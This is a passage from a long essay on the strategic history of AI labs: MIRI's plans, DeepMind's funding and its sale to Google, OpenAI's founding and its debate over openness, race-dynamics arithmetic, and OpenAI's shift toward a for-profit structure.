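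Another reply was that the plan could fail without doing harm, because its first step was mathematics and a team that could not finish the mathematics would have nothing to launch. This is roughly what happened. Dai answered that a former employee had told him about MIRI's attempts to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. This evidence is second-hand but, if accurate, would make the plan less harmless than it looks.

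### Building AI and talking about it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side in a comment he described as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocate. His main point was that Dai had conflated trying to build a friendly AI with loudly telling people how important AI would be. The Institute could have done either without the other.

Byrnes doubts that the building plan sped anything up. He would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI to superintelligence. More likely, Hassabis expected that MIRI would never build anything powerful, and DeepMind took a very different technical route. The publicity more plausibly sped things up, but it also helped create the field of alignment, and Byrnes tends to think that people should hear about a threat to their lives.

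The known links between the Institute and the companies fit his account. Legg reportedly came across the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that Altman once credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI". Neither Legg nor Altman needed to believe that the Institute would build anything.

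This is a problem for the view that better strategy would have prevented the harm. In 2004 Dai advised putting more resources into publicity, as Byrnes noticed. Dai was the Institute's most persistent critic and was right about several weaknesses of its plan, but still recommended more of the activity that probably did more to start companies. A second strategist might have seen the problem with this advice, but most would probably also have advised telling people about the danger, because that is the natural thing to do.

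Byrnes also thought that most of Dai's other objections apply to every AGI project. A large international project, for example, might also miss hidden problems or put great power within a few people's reach. If he is right, these objections are reasons not to build AGI at all, and they don't show that MIRI's version was especially bad. He was unconvinced by the idea of breeding geniuses, since those already alive have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe.

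### How DeepMind found its first investor

Much of what is known about DeepMind's early years comes from Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who published a biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, in 2026. In an interview with Ferriss (2026), *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, he traced the company to a 2009 lecture by Legg. Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 and added that it might do things people could not control. When an audience member asked how to stop it, Legg repeated the question and giggled. Mallaby thinks people laugh at the idea of annihilation because it is too absurd to take in. The lecture shows that Legg knew about the danger a year before he helped found the company.

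Hardly anyone wanted to fund DeepMind. Before Thiel, the closest thing it had to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that AGI had a deeply religious side and was a search for "God's algorithm". Legg then took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. According to the *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography on the blog Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced the two of them to Thiel.

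Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, championed the investment. Most investors thought AI was a dead end. Thiel encouraged partners to back unpopular ideas and gave them the freedom to do it, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of Mallaby's account. Summify's summary of a Mallaby interview describes some tension between Thiel's hands-off approach and Nosek's enthusiasm. Thiel also disliked the location. He compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, according to the *Book Review* in the newsletter AI Book Review.

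So the investors' main reason had little to do with safety. Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because few other people were. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. That autumn, AlexNet, an image-recognition system from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, had beaten its competitors by a wide margin, and large companies had begun competing for the few researchers who understood neural networks. Given these events, his judgement seems less bizarre than the *Book review* on the forum LessWrong claims.

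### Whether anyone asked what the money would do

There is no sign that anyone involved asked how a well-funded AGI company would affect everybody else. Dai looked online for Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction and found none. The omission is striking because Shulman, at the same institute, had written about AI arms races the year before, though between states, not companies.

Of the people involved, Yudkowsky is the most likely to have acted differently with better analysis. He had little to lose by keeping quiet, and he had changed his mind about bigger questions than this one. His book with Soares also lists the introduction among things that MIRI regards with "ambivalence or regret", though this is weaker evidence than a doubt written down in 2010 would be, because by 2025 he knew how things had turned out.

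But Yudkowsky was also easy to replace. Legg already belonged to this circle, Thiel was one of the Institute's main donors, and all of them were at the same event. Another guest could have introduced Hassabis to Thiel, or Hassabis could have approached Thiel himself. Persuading Yudkowsky to hold back would probably have achieved very little unless he had also persuaded Thiel to.

Thiel and Nosek would have been much harder to persuade. They were looking for improbable bets with huge returns, and a paper explaining that AGI might give its owner a decisive lead over everyone else reads a lot like a reason to invest. Hassabis and Legg were also driven by curiosity, an incentive that is easy to overlook because it looks innocent. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes an exchange in which Hinton told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing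 the research, then, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hassabis talks about science in the same spirit, and told Mallaby that reality was "screaming" at him to understand it.

DeepMind probably could not have found the money elsewhere quickly in 2010. London's venture capitalists were unlikely to help, and Gammon's reasons for being interested were unusual enough to suggest that few other investors shared them. Raising money would have been much easier by 2013, because AlexNet, which owed nothing to DeepMind, had shown investors that neural networks worked. A refusal from Thiel might therefore have delayed the founders by two or three years.

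That estimate assumes they would have kept trying. Hassabis's video-game studio had already closed, and he might have gone back to neuroscience. Google had started a neural-network group, Google Brain, in 2011, so the technology would have advanced in any case, but a company whose declared goal was AGI might have come later. The replacement argument is therefore weak for the 2010 investment, though it is strong for the introduction that led to it.

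### Investors who wanted to keep watch

Tallinn and Musk invested in DeepMind for different reasons from Thiel's. Tallinn did not take part in the first round, but his fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. He has said he invests in AI companies to stay close to the people who build the technology and to argue for safety from the inside. Musk said in a television interview in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not for the return.

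A small stake can buy information and some access, but not control. One per cent of a company that sold for more than $500 million is worth about $5 million, and it does not let the holder stop a sale or a research project. The money also helps the company grow, so the investment makes sense for a worried investor only if their influence slows the company or makes it safer by enough to outweigh that growth. Other investors might have supplied the same sum by the second and third rounds, which makes Tallinn's choice easier to defend than funding the first round would have been.

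Musk boasted about his investment in DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and the boast contributed to Google's decision to buy the company, according to both the LessWrong and Millicosm reviews of Mallaby's book. Musk therefore probably helped Google, the company he came to distrust most, acquire DeepMind, which he certainly did not want. General research on AI strategy would not have stopped him from boasting to a friend, but a short warning that publicity attracts buyers might have, if it came from somebody he listened to.

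### The sale to Google

By 2013 DeepMind's staff was growing, their salaries were rising fast, and Thiel was no longer willing to pay for them. Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California, and he hated it. Musk tried to buy the company, reportedly to safeguard it for humanity. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after deciding that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could credibly promise the computing power he wanted.

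The founders asked for safeguards as well as money. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported in January 2014 that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Other conditions ruled out military uses and let DeepMind keep some independence and its London headquarters. These were unusual demands for a company with no products, but Hassabis seems to have meant them, since he gave up a higher price for the deal he preferred.

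The demands were based on a theory of how to avoid a race. Hassabis hoped to bring the best AI developers together in a single team, something like the Manhattan Project. The team would build superintelligence carefully because it had no rival to beat. This is close to the merger that *Racing to the Precipice* recommended. But a single team prevents a race only if everyone capable of starting a rival team trusts it, and once Google owned the team, they had to trust Google too.

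The oversight committee showed how little of that trust there was. Hassabis invited Musk to join, partly to avoid hard feelings, and the committee met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans there, and before the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, partly out of fear of Google's control. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

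Inviting them was reasonable but had a serious flaw. An oversight committee needs members who worry about AI and are powerful enough for Google to take seriously. In 2015 such people could also afford to start a competitor, and at the meeting they learned how far ahead DeepMind was. That knowledge may have helped to create a rival. The founders could have foreseen this by asking what each member would do if the meeting frightened him.

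Suleyman pushed harder than the other founders for Google to accept an ethics and safety board with real authority. Mallaby says in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that Hassabis was not always attached to the Google deal. There was considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure to regain some independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, under Hassabis, to compete in language models.

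None of the main safeguards survived. Millicosm's *Book Review* calls the plan for oversight a complete failure, since there is no committee today and Google has fully absorbed the company. In 2026 Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind after failing to stop a deal that lets the US Department of War use Google's models for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* contrasts this with the terms of the 2014 sale and calls it a cautionary tale. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive that August, during what *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a major restructuring after delayed models and a series of departures.

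### Whether DeepMind could have stayed independent

The LessWrong review argues that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty. I think this is only moderate evidence about 2014, because both companies raised their money after DeepMind had shown what such a laboratory could do and Google's purchase had shown investors what one might be worth. In 2014, DeepMind had a program that could play some Atari games, and its richest early backer had just withdrawn. Musk might have paid, but without Thiel it was doubtful that he could raise enough.

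If Hassabis had refused Google, the most likely buyer would have been Facebook, which had the money and wanted the company. Selling to Facebook would probably not have been safer. The replacement argument is therefore quite a good defense of the sale, at least if DeepMind needed a rich owner. It doesn't justify the terms, because those depended on what the founders asked for.

Better analysis could have improved the terms of the sale. Hassabis already knew that a large corporation might misuse AI, since he had bargained over that risk. But he lacked a way to hold Google to its promises after the sale, when the founders' main remaining threat was to resign. Corporate lawyers knew several ways to make promises harder to break. For example, the contract could have given outsiders a veto over military work, or allowed the founders to buy the company back if Google dissolved the board. Google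 might have refused, and a determined owner can often find a way around a contract. But the founders were best placed to ask in January 2014, when two of the richest companies in the world both wanted to buy DeepMind.

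## The founding of OpenAI, 2015

On 25 May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to ask whether they should start a competitor. Altman ran Y Combinator, a Californian firm that funds start-ups. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top fifty researchers, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

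Altman wrote this email before he had a company to defend, so it is better evidence of his reasons than anything he or Musk has said since. It became public because Musk later sued OpenAI, in a case he lost in 2026. The released emails are those that lawyers on one side or the other found useful, and the founders may have discussed arguments in person that do not appear in them.

### From the first email to the launch

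A month later Altman proposed a plan to Musk. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building, aiming to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Safety would be a "first-class requirement". Five people would govern the project and decide what was good for the world when this was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Hassabis had wanted a Manhattan Project too, and a second one would create the race that a single project might prevent. The released emails contain no discussion of joining DeepMind or of pressing Google for stronger safeguards, although Musk sat on DeepMind's oversight committee that year.

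Altman did think about incentives inside the laboratory. He wanted researchers to earn well without their pay depending on what they built, which he expected to reduce the conflict of interest. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release, but not the development, of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected that paying people partly in Y Combinator stock would muddle their incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had questioned the non-profit form from the start.

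Both men were aware of how money affects individual researchers, but neither asked in these messages how competition would affect the laboratory as a whole. It would face pressure to keep up with Google however it paid its staff.

The plan changed a good deal in six months:

| | June 2015 | November 2015 | Launch, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz | Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders | Musk and Altman as co-chairs |
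| Openness | An "ongoing conversation" about what to publish | Board approval before releasing dangerous technology | A public promise to make everything available to everyone |
| Money | A building | $100 million, then $1 billion | $1 billion in pledges |
| Pay | A competitive salary and Y Combinator stock | $175,000 a year plus stock | $275,000 plus stock, from the day after the launch |

The funding figure rose because of Musk. Greg Brockman, who was recruiting the team, had a draft announcement that gave $100 million, and Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not. He put in about $38 million over the first years, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

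DeepMind caused the jump in pay. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everybody "massive counteroffers" and that its staff were cornering recruits at the field's main conference. He proposed raising each recruit's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk offered to phone anyone who was wavering. Sutskever, a Google scientist who had studied under Geoffrey Hinton, gave his final answer only that day.

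In November Brockman had hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. By February, before OpenAI had built anything, Musk was already focused on competing with DeepMind. He told Brockman that DeepMind was causing "extreme mental stress" and that without the best people in the world they would be badly beaten. He also wanted a significant result within six to nine months so that talented people would take notice.

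### What the founders had read

OpenAI's founders had heard that AI was dangerous. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He explained that such a machine could wipe people out without being evil, in pursuit of some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

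His sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, came out in the first week of March, going by Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). In it he called on governments to regulate and to monitor the companies working on such machines. He suggested that beyond a certain point development should happen only on computers with no network connection. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, because a great deal would depend on the first such machine. He also doubted that a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead. So twelve weeks before he told Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, Altman thought governments could at least influence how it was developed.

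Altman thanked Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"), Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser for reading drafts of both posts. All three had taken part in the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, and Muehlhauser had run MIRI when it was publishing on AI races. Altman therefore had direct access to people who knew the literature, but they were commenting on an essay about regulation, and there is no sign that he asked them about founding a laboratory.

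Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014. In January 2015 he spoke in the same session as Bostrom at the Puerto Rico conference. The session was about the possibility of an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI keeps improving AI), one of the programme's four themes (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Its questions included whether people could contain the resulting AI and whether a friendly one was feasible. Shane Legg and Yudkowsky were on the panel. Soon afterwards Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety and AI's wider effects, as the Future of Humanity Institute reported.

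None of the sessions was about competition between developers. However, Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *Racing to the Precipice* with a third author, were there, and the timetable left more than two hours free each weekend afternoon. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include Musk and Sutskever, but not Altman, who by one account met Bostrom separately that year. Musk and Sutskever could easily have heard during that free time why an extra team might make a race more dangerous. Outsiders don't know what they discussed, because the organisers kept the press out and barred participants from sharing what others had said.

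Altman and Musk clearly believed that it would matter enormously who built advanced AI first. According to the literature on AI races, when several teams believe this, each of them cuts corners on safety. *Superintelligence* makes the same point, so anyone who had finished the book had come across it. The founders had therefore either heard the relevant arguments about the danger and about races or could easily have found them. But nobody had published an analysis of how a new, safety-minded laboratory would affect the others, and on that question the founders did lack knowledge.

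### The dispute over openness

The published criticism of OpenAI came after the launch, and most of it concerned the plan to share its technology with everyone rather than whether the laboratory should exist. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Musk said that many AIs were probably safer than a few, and Altman promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs together would contain the occasional bad actor more reliably than a single, vastly more powerful AI would.

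Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, responded in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, who spends years testing a system before switching it on, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. Dr. Amoral is faster, so the best hope is that the ablest researchers all work for Dr. Good. Alexander argued that publishing the research destroys this advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it immediately, and the most careless person with a big enough computer then sets the pace for everyone.

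The argument assumes that AI might jump from modest to superhuman ability very quickly, which Alexander called a "hard takeoff", and that such an AI is difficult to control. He agreed that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness helps to stop one owner from gathering too much power. But he thought this benefit was small, because governments can break up a monopoly that grows slowly. An owner could gain power faster than the government could respond only if AI went very quickly from weak to stronger than the American military. That would be a hard takeoff, when publishing the design is most dangerous.

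Bill Hibbard, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had been in Puerto Rico, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, so a published design would be of little use to a lone madman. He was right about the computing, which rules out the careless individual in Alexander's story but not a careless company or government with a data centre, and these were always the likelier versions of Dr. Amoral.

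The essay reached OpenAI's founders quickly. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the released copy, apparently Hassabis, wrote to Musk asking for his answer to Alexander and arguing that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might well increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Within an hour Sutskever replied that as they got closer to building AI it would make sense to be less open. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

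This was a smaller change of mind than it looks. In June Altman had expected to keep some work private, and the November bylaw was written on the assumption that the board might withhold dangerous technology. The unqualified promise to Levy was the exception, and it helped the new laboratory compete for researchers who like to publish their work. Brockman was more careful in March, when he told a magazine's fact-checker that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

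Bostrom's own analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), appeared a few months after the launch. He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. His main worry was that openness brings competitors closer together, so that the leader can no longer pause without losing its lead. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build, and work on it can start only once the rest of the AI is finished. A team with a year's lead can build it and still be first, but a team with a month's lead has to choose between safety and winning. If enough rivals are close behind, at least one of them will probably go ahead without the mechanism. The same dilemma arises if a safe AI runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

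Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check. Competition among many humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet. If laboratories all build on the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw. But he saw advantages in openness too. Outside experts can spot dangers that a laboratory's own staff would rather not see. And if developers trust that they will share the benefits even if they lose the race, they have less reason to put speed before safety, which in the race model means lower enmity. Bostrom thanked all three founders of DeepMind for comments or discussion and none of OpenAI's. DeepMind had an interest in the answer, though that doesn't make him wrong.

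People who worked on AI safety disagreed among themselves. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) reported this disagreement in *Clopen AI* that August, and thought that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI. She had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The institute's website had republished Alexander's criticism, yet Tegmark treated the creation of OpenAI as good news in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. A founder who had consulted the safety community in 2015 would probably have received mixed advice and some encouragement.

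More research before 2015 could have produced the objection to openness sooner, since Alexander needed less than a week. But this would not have made much difference, because the founders accepted the objection in time to act on it. Accepting it also served their own interests, since any laboratory with rivals benefits from keeping its best work secret. Accepting that they should not start a rival to DeepMind, however, would have meant giving up the whole project.

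### The case for a counterweight

The founders' best argument was that AI needed an alternative to Google, and it did not depend on openness. By 2015 Google owned DeepMind, had its own Google Brain group and employed many of the leading researchers. Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If one company was going to build the most powerful technology in history, everybody else would depend on its owners' judgement. A non-profit would have no shareholders to enrich, and it could draw researchers away from Google and give those who worried about AI somewhere else to work.

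Google never gave DeepMind the independent oversight that DeepMind's founders had negotiated for. OpenAI's founders were therefore right not to rely on that oversight, and they had some reason to doubt the advice in the race literature to merge.

Musk's quarrel with Larry Page may well have hardened his distrust of Google, but it cannot have been the only reason for OpenAI. Musk told the court that the whole story went back to an argument in which Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to machines, according to Fortune (2026). By his account, Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans as long as AI survived. Musk then considered what the opposite of Google would be and settled on "an open-source non-profit", as Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports. This is Musk's own version of a private quarrel, given under oath while he was suing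 OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission. The dates do not fit well either. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at a party in July 2015, when Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013, two years before Musk acted on it. In November 2015, after both dates, Musk was recommending an ordinary company.

A little arithmetic shows what the counterweight argument needs. Count a disaster as 0 and a good future without a monopoly as 1. With Google alone in front, let the chance of disaster be a, and let m be the share of a good future's value that people lose because one company controls it. On average that future is worth (1 − a)(1 − m). Now suppose, generously, that a rival removes the monopoly problem altogether but changes the chance of disaster to b. The rival is worth founding if

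b < 1 − (1 − a)(1 − m).

If a monopoly's risk of disaster (a) is 10%, and a monopoly that avoids disaster still destroys 20% of the future's value (m), a rival leaves humanity better off as long as the risk with both teams (b) stays below 28%, almost triple the monopoly's risk. If m is only 5%, b has to stay below 14.5%. If b is 67%, the race model's figure for two hostile teams, a rival is worth having only if the monopoly would destroy more than about 63% of the future's value.

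Alexander thought m was small. He would have preferred constitutional government to rule by Larry Page, but he didn't think rule by Page was nearly as bad as human extinction. Musk thought m was very large, and wrote in February 2016 that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. Reasonable people can disagree about this, since no company has ever ruled with a superintelligence. The founders wrote a lot about m in their 2015 emails but nothing about the gap between b and a, which is the strategic question and the one the race model could help answer.

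*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from 2017, argues that however dangerous DeepMind might have been without a race, a credible close competitor makes it more dangerous. DeepMind was already funding safety research, and the next company to use OpenAI's published results might not. DeepMind's first reaction to the new non-profit was competitive, as it tried to hire OpenAI's staff. However, OpenAI did achieve its immediate goal as a counterweight, since Google does not have a monopoly on advanced AI today. Whether the founders made a mistake depends on how much harm achieving that goal caused.

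### Safety as a route to power

A less charitable reading, for which the emails offer some support, is that the founders wanted to build the most important technology in the world and safety gave them a respectable reason to. Within three sentences, Altman goes from saying that AI can't be stopped to saying that it would be good to build it before Google does. In his June plan, he is one of five people who would decide what was good for humanity. In the same message, he advises delaying an open letter on regulation until the laboratory is under way. He expected more people to support regulation by then, which is a fair tactical reason, but he also put the laboratory ahead of regulation, which he had publicly recommended three months earlier.

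Before he helped to found OpenAI, Musk had tried to buy its rival DeepMind, and had said that he invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on the technology. All of these moves would have brought him closer to controlling AI. In December he spoke to the OpenAI staff as if they were in a contest he wanted to win, telling them that they were outgunned "by a ridiculous margin", that they had right on their side, and that he liked the odds. Two years later Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman in writing whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and told Musk that his terms could make him a dictator.

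There is also good evidence against a purely cynical reading. Altman described AI as a threat to human survival before he approached Musk, and the rules he proposed would have bound his own laboratory. Musk gave away $10 million for research in January 2015, before OpenAI existed to benefit from it. Both chose a form of organisation that made it hard for them to profit, which suggests they were not only after money.

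As incentives, power and status fit the evidence better than money, and they are compatible with sincere fear of AI. Four days after the launch, the philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out that removing a financial incentive does not remove every way for things to go wrong (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). He also asked who would define a good outcome for humanity. Altman's first plan gave that role to himself, Musk and three other wealthy men.

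Someone who sincerely fears AI and also wants to lead could, for example, pay for safety research, campaign for regulation, press Google for better oversight or start a laboratory. Musk and Altman each tried at least one of the other options during 2015, but they put most of their effort into the laboratory, the only option that would put them in charge. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would an honest belief that the other options were too weak. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful, "whether or not they really are so".

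With the same ambition but better analysis, the two men would probably have chosen different terms for OpenAI. They changed their position on openness in a morning, and Musk was already criticizing the structure. A good paper on how rivalry affects a non-profit might have led them to create a stronger board or a rule on when to stop competing. It is hard to see what argument against founding OpenAI at all they would have accepted. In the race model, an extra team adds risk, but an ambitious founder can always answer that this particular team will be the careful one. Even Alexander, who saw the danger clearly, ended his essay by hoping that the founders were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't.

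### Whether a rival would have appeared anyway

In his first email, Altman made a replacement argument: AI would happen anyway, so somebody other than Google might as well do it first. The premise could be true without supporting the conclusion, because if Google was going to build AI regardless, a new laboratory added a competitor instead of replacing one. To show that OpenAI made no difference, its defenders need the stronger claim that another serious rival to DeepMind would have appeared at about the same time.

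Even without OpenAI, Google was very unlikely to have the field to itself for long, because plenty of other companies were already investing. Bostrom named Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu alongside Google as regular contributors to AI research, and Brockman's notes from February 2016 show how hard companies were competing for staff. Facebook was paying one of the people he wanted $800,000 a year, mostly in stock, and Apple was offering around $550,000 in cash. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, which would have drawn in more investors anyway.

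But these companies were not yet rivals of the kind OpenAI became. Most wanted AI to improve products they already sold, and few people with money took AGI seriously as a goal. OpenAI also had an advantage that an ordinary start-up would have lacked, because its recruits believed they were doing the right thing. It offered them a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while a leading Google researcher it was interviewing earned $765,000 in cash and stock. Their belief made up for much of the difference. When DeepMind's counteroffers were on their way, Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. A commercial laboratory would have had to pay the market price, and DeepMind might have outbid it. Concern about AI safety therefore lowered OpenAI's wage bill as well as inspiring its founders.

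Musk was harder to replace than Altman's idea. He guaranteed the money, and his name helped with recruitment. He also told the court that he was the only founder who could get Microsoft's chief executive on the phone, though he had an interest in saying so. Altman had other rich people in mind and might have gone ahead without Musk on a smaller scale. Even if the two men had never spoken, a well-funded laboratory with AGI as its declared goal would probably have appeared by about 2018, a delay of roughly two or three years. This estimate is rough, and the delay would be shorter if AlphaGo alone would have brought in a billionaire.

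Defenders can also argue that a later rival would have been worse. Mark Zuckerberg was calling Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. If the alternative to OpenAI was a laboratory run by people who thought like that, founding one run by more worried people looks better. This argument works only if OpenAI took the place of such a laboratory, but Facebook's carried on as before. OpenAI may have slowed Facebook slightly by hiring a few people whom Facebook wanted, but its main effect was to add another laboratory.

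A delay of two or three years matters if the world would have used the time well. Bostrom thought in 2016 that the field of AI safety was probably growing faster than AI capabilities. If that growth did not depend on progress in AI, slower progress would have let safety work catch up before the most powerful systems arrived. But it may well have depended on that progress, since AI safety tends to attract money and people when AI does something impressive, and a few years with less impressive results might have attracted less of both. Anyone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases, and who cares mainly about people alive now, will count every year of delay as a loss, because almost 1% of the population dies each year. For someone who cares mainly about avoiding extinction, even a modest delay in 2015 would have been worthwhile if somebody was ready to use it.

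## OpenAI's turn from non-profit to commercial competitor, 2017–2019

OpenAI was a pure non-profit for a little over three years. By March 2019 most of its staff worked for a new company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft agreed to put in $1 billion. OpenAI's leaders had by then written twice that a race to AGI could end very badly, so they had heard the argument. But in 2015 they had not known how much their work would cost.

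### How a video game changed the budget

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that top people produced such ideas, and that massive computer clusters were worth getting but played "a less important role". If he was right, a non-profit could compete, because its main cost would be the salaries of a few dozen researchers. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this message and the others that the court and OpenAI released.

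Sixteen months later Sutskever had changed his mind. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and even the simplified one-against-one version took more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment. Sutskever explained that in the past, a big cluster let a company run many experiments at once but didn't speed up any single large one, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment. The smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger, and OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs (the graphics chips used for training) within two months.

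The founders and their partners mentioned these sums over the next year and a half, and one from before:

| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $50 million over three years | Computing that Microsoft offered to donate |
| July 2017 | Up to $18 million in the first year | Growing from 600 GPUs to 5,000 |
| July 2017 | Less than $10 billion in total | Sutskever's estimate of the hardware needed for AGI |
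| August 2017 | $100 million | One data centre |
| August 2017 | $200 million to $1 billion | A first round of fundraising |
| November 2017 | Up to $150 million | The budget for 2018 |
| December 2018 | "Billions per year" | What Musk thought OpenAI needed to matter at all |

Donors could have paid the first year's $18 million, but Sutskever expected spending on hardware to rise exponentially. If it only tripled every year, it would reach about $1.5 billion in the fifth year. Google also had a long head start. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain alone had around 100,000 GPUs.

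Cloud companies had been giving OpenAI cheap computing in return for good publicity, but the discounts had limits. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers for the Dota project. One of Nadella's executives replied that he would not "take a complete bath" for the attention, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI rented the machines from Google, which it had been founded to counterbalance.

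Donations fell far short of what OpenAI needed. In November 2017 Musk complained to Brockman that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash, and that people whose names were on the website had given nothing. He said donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions in donations, and Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, noted that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy disliked the idea of a for-profit and might give much more if OpenAI remained a charity. Altman mentioned $100 million, which would have covered eight months of the largest budget for 2018, but Karnofsky had not committed.

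By January 2018 Brockman could report that the people he had met had both an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments".

### The fight over control

Musk agreed that the structure had to change. In July 2017 he told Brockman that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be right any longer. Brockman then sketched three stages: a research non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit company for research and chips from 2018, and a government project at an unknown date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat a top professional at one-on-one Dota. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

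Six weeks of negotiation followed. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with 50–60% of the shares and the right to appoint four of the first seven directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, because he expected the board to grow to about sixteen, with him still appointing four. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's appointees could therefore have stopped the board from growing, which would have let him keep control for as long as he wanted.

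According to OpenAI, Musk also said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. The company published this account while he was suing it, but his own email supports the main point about control.

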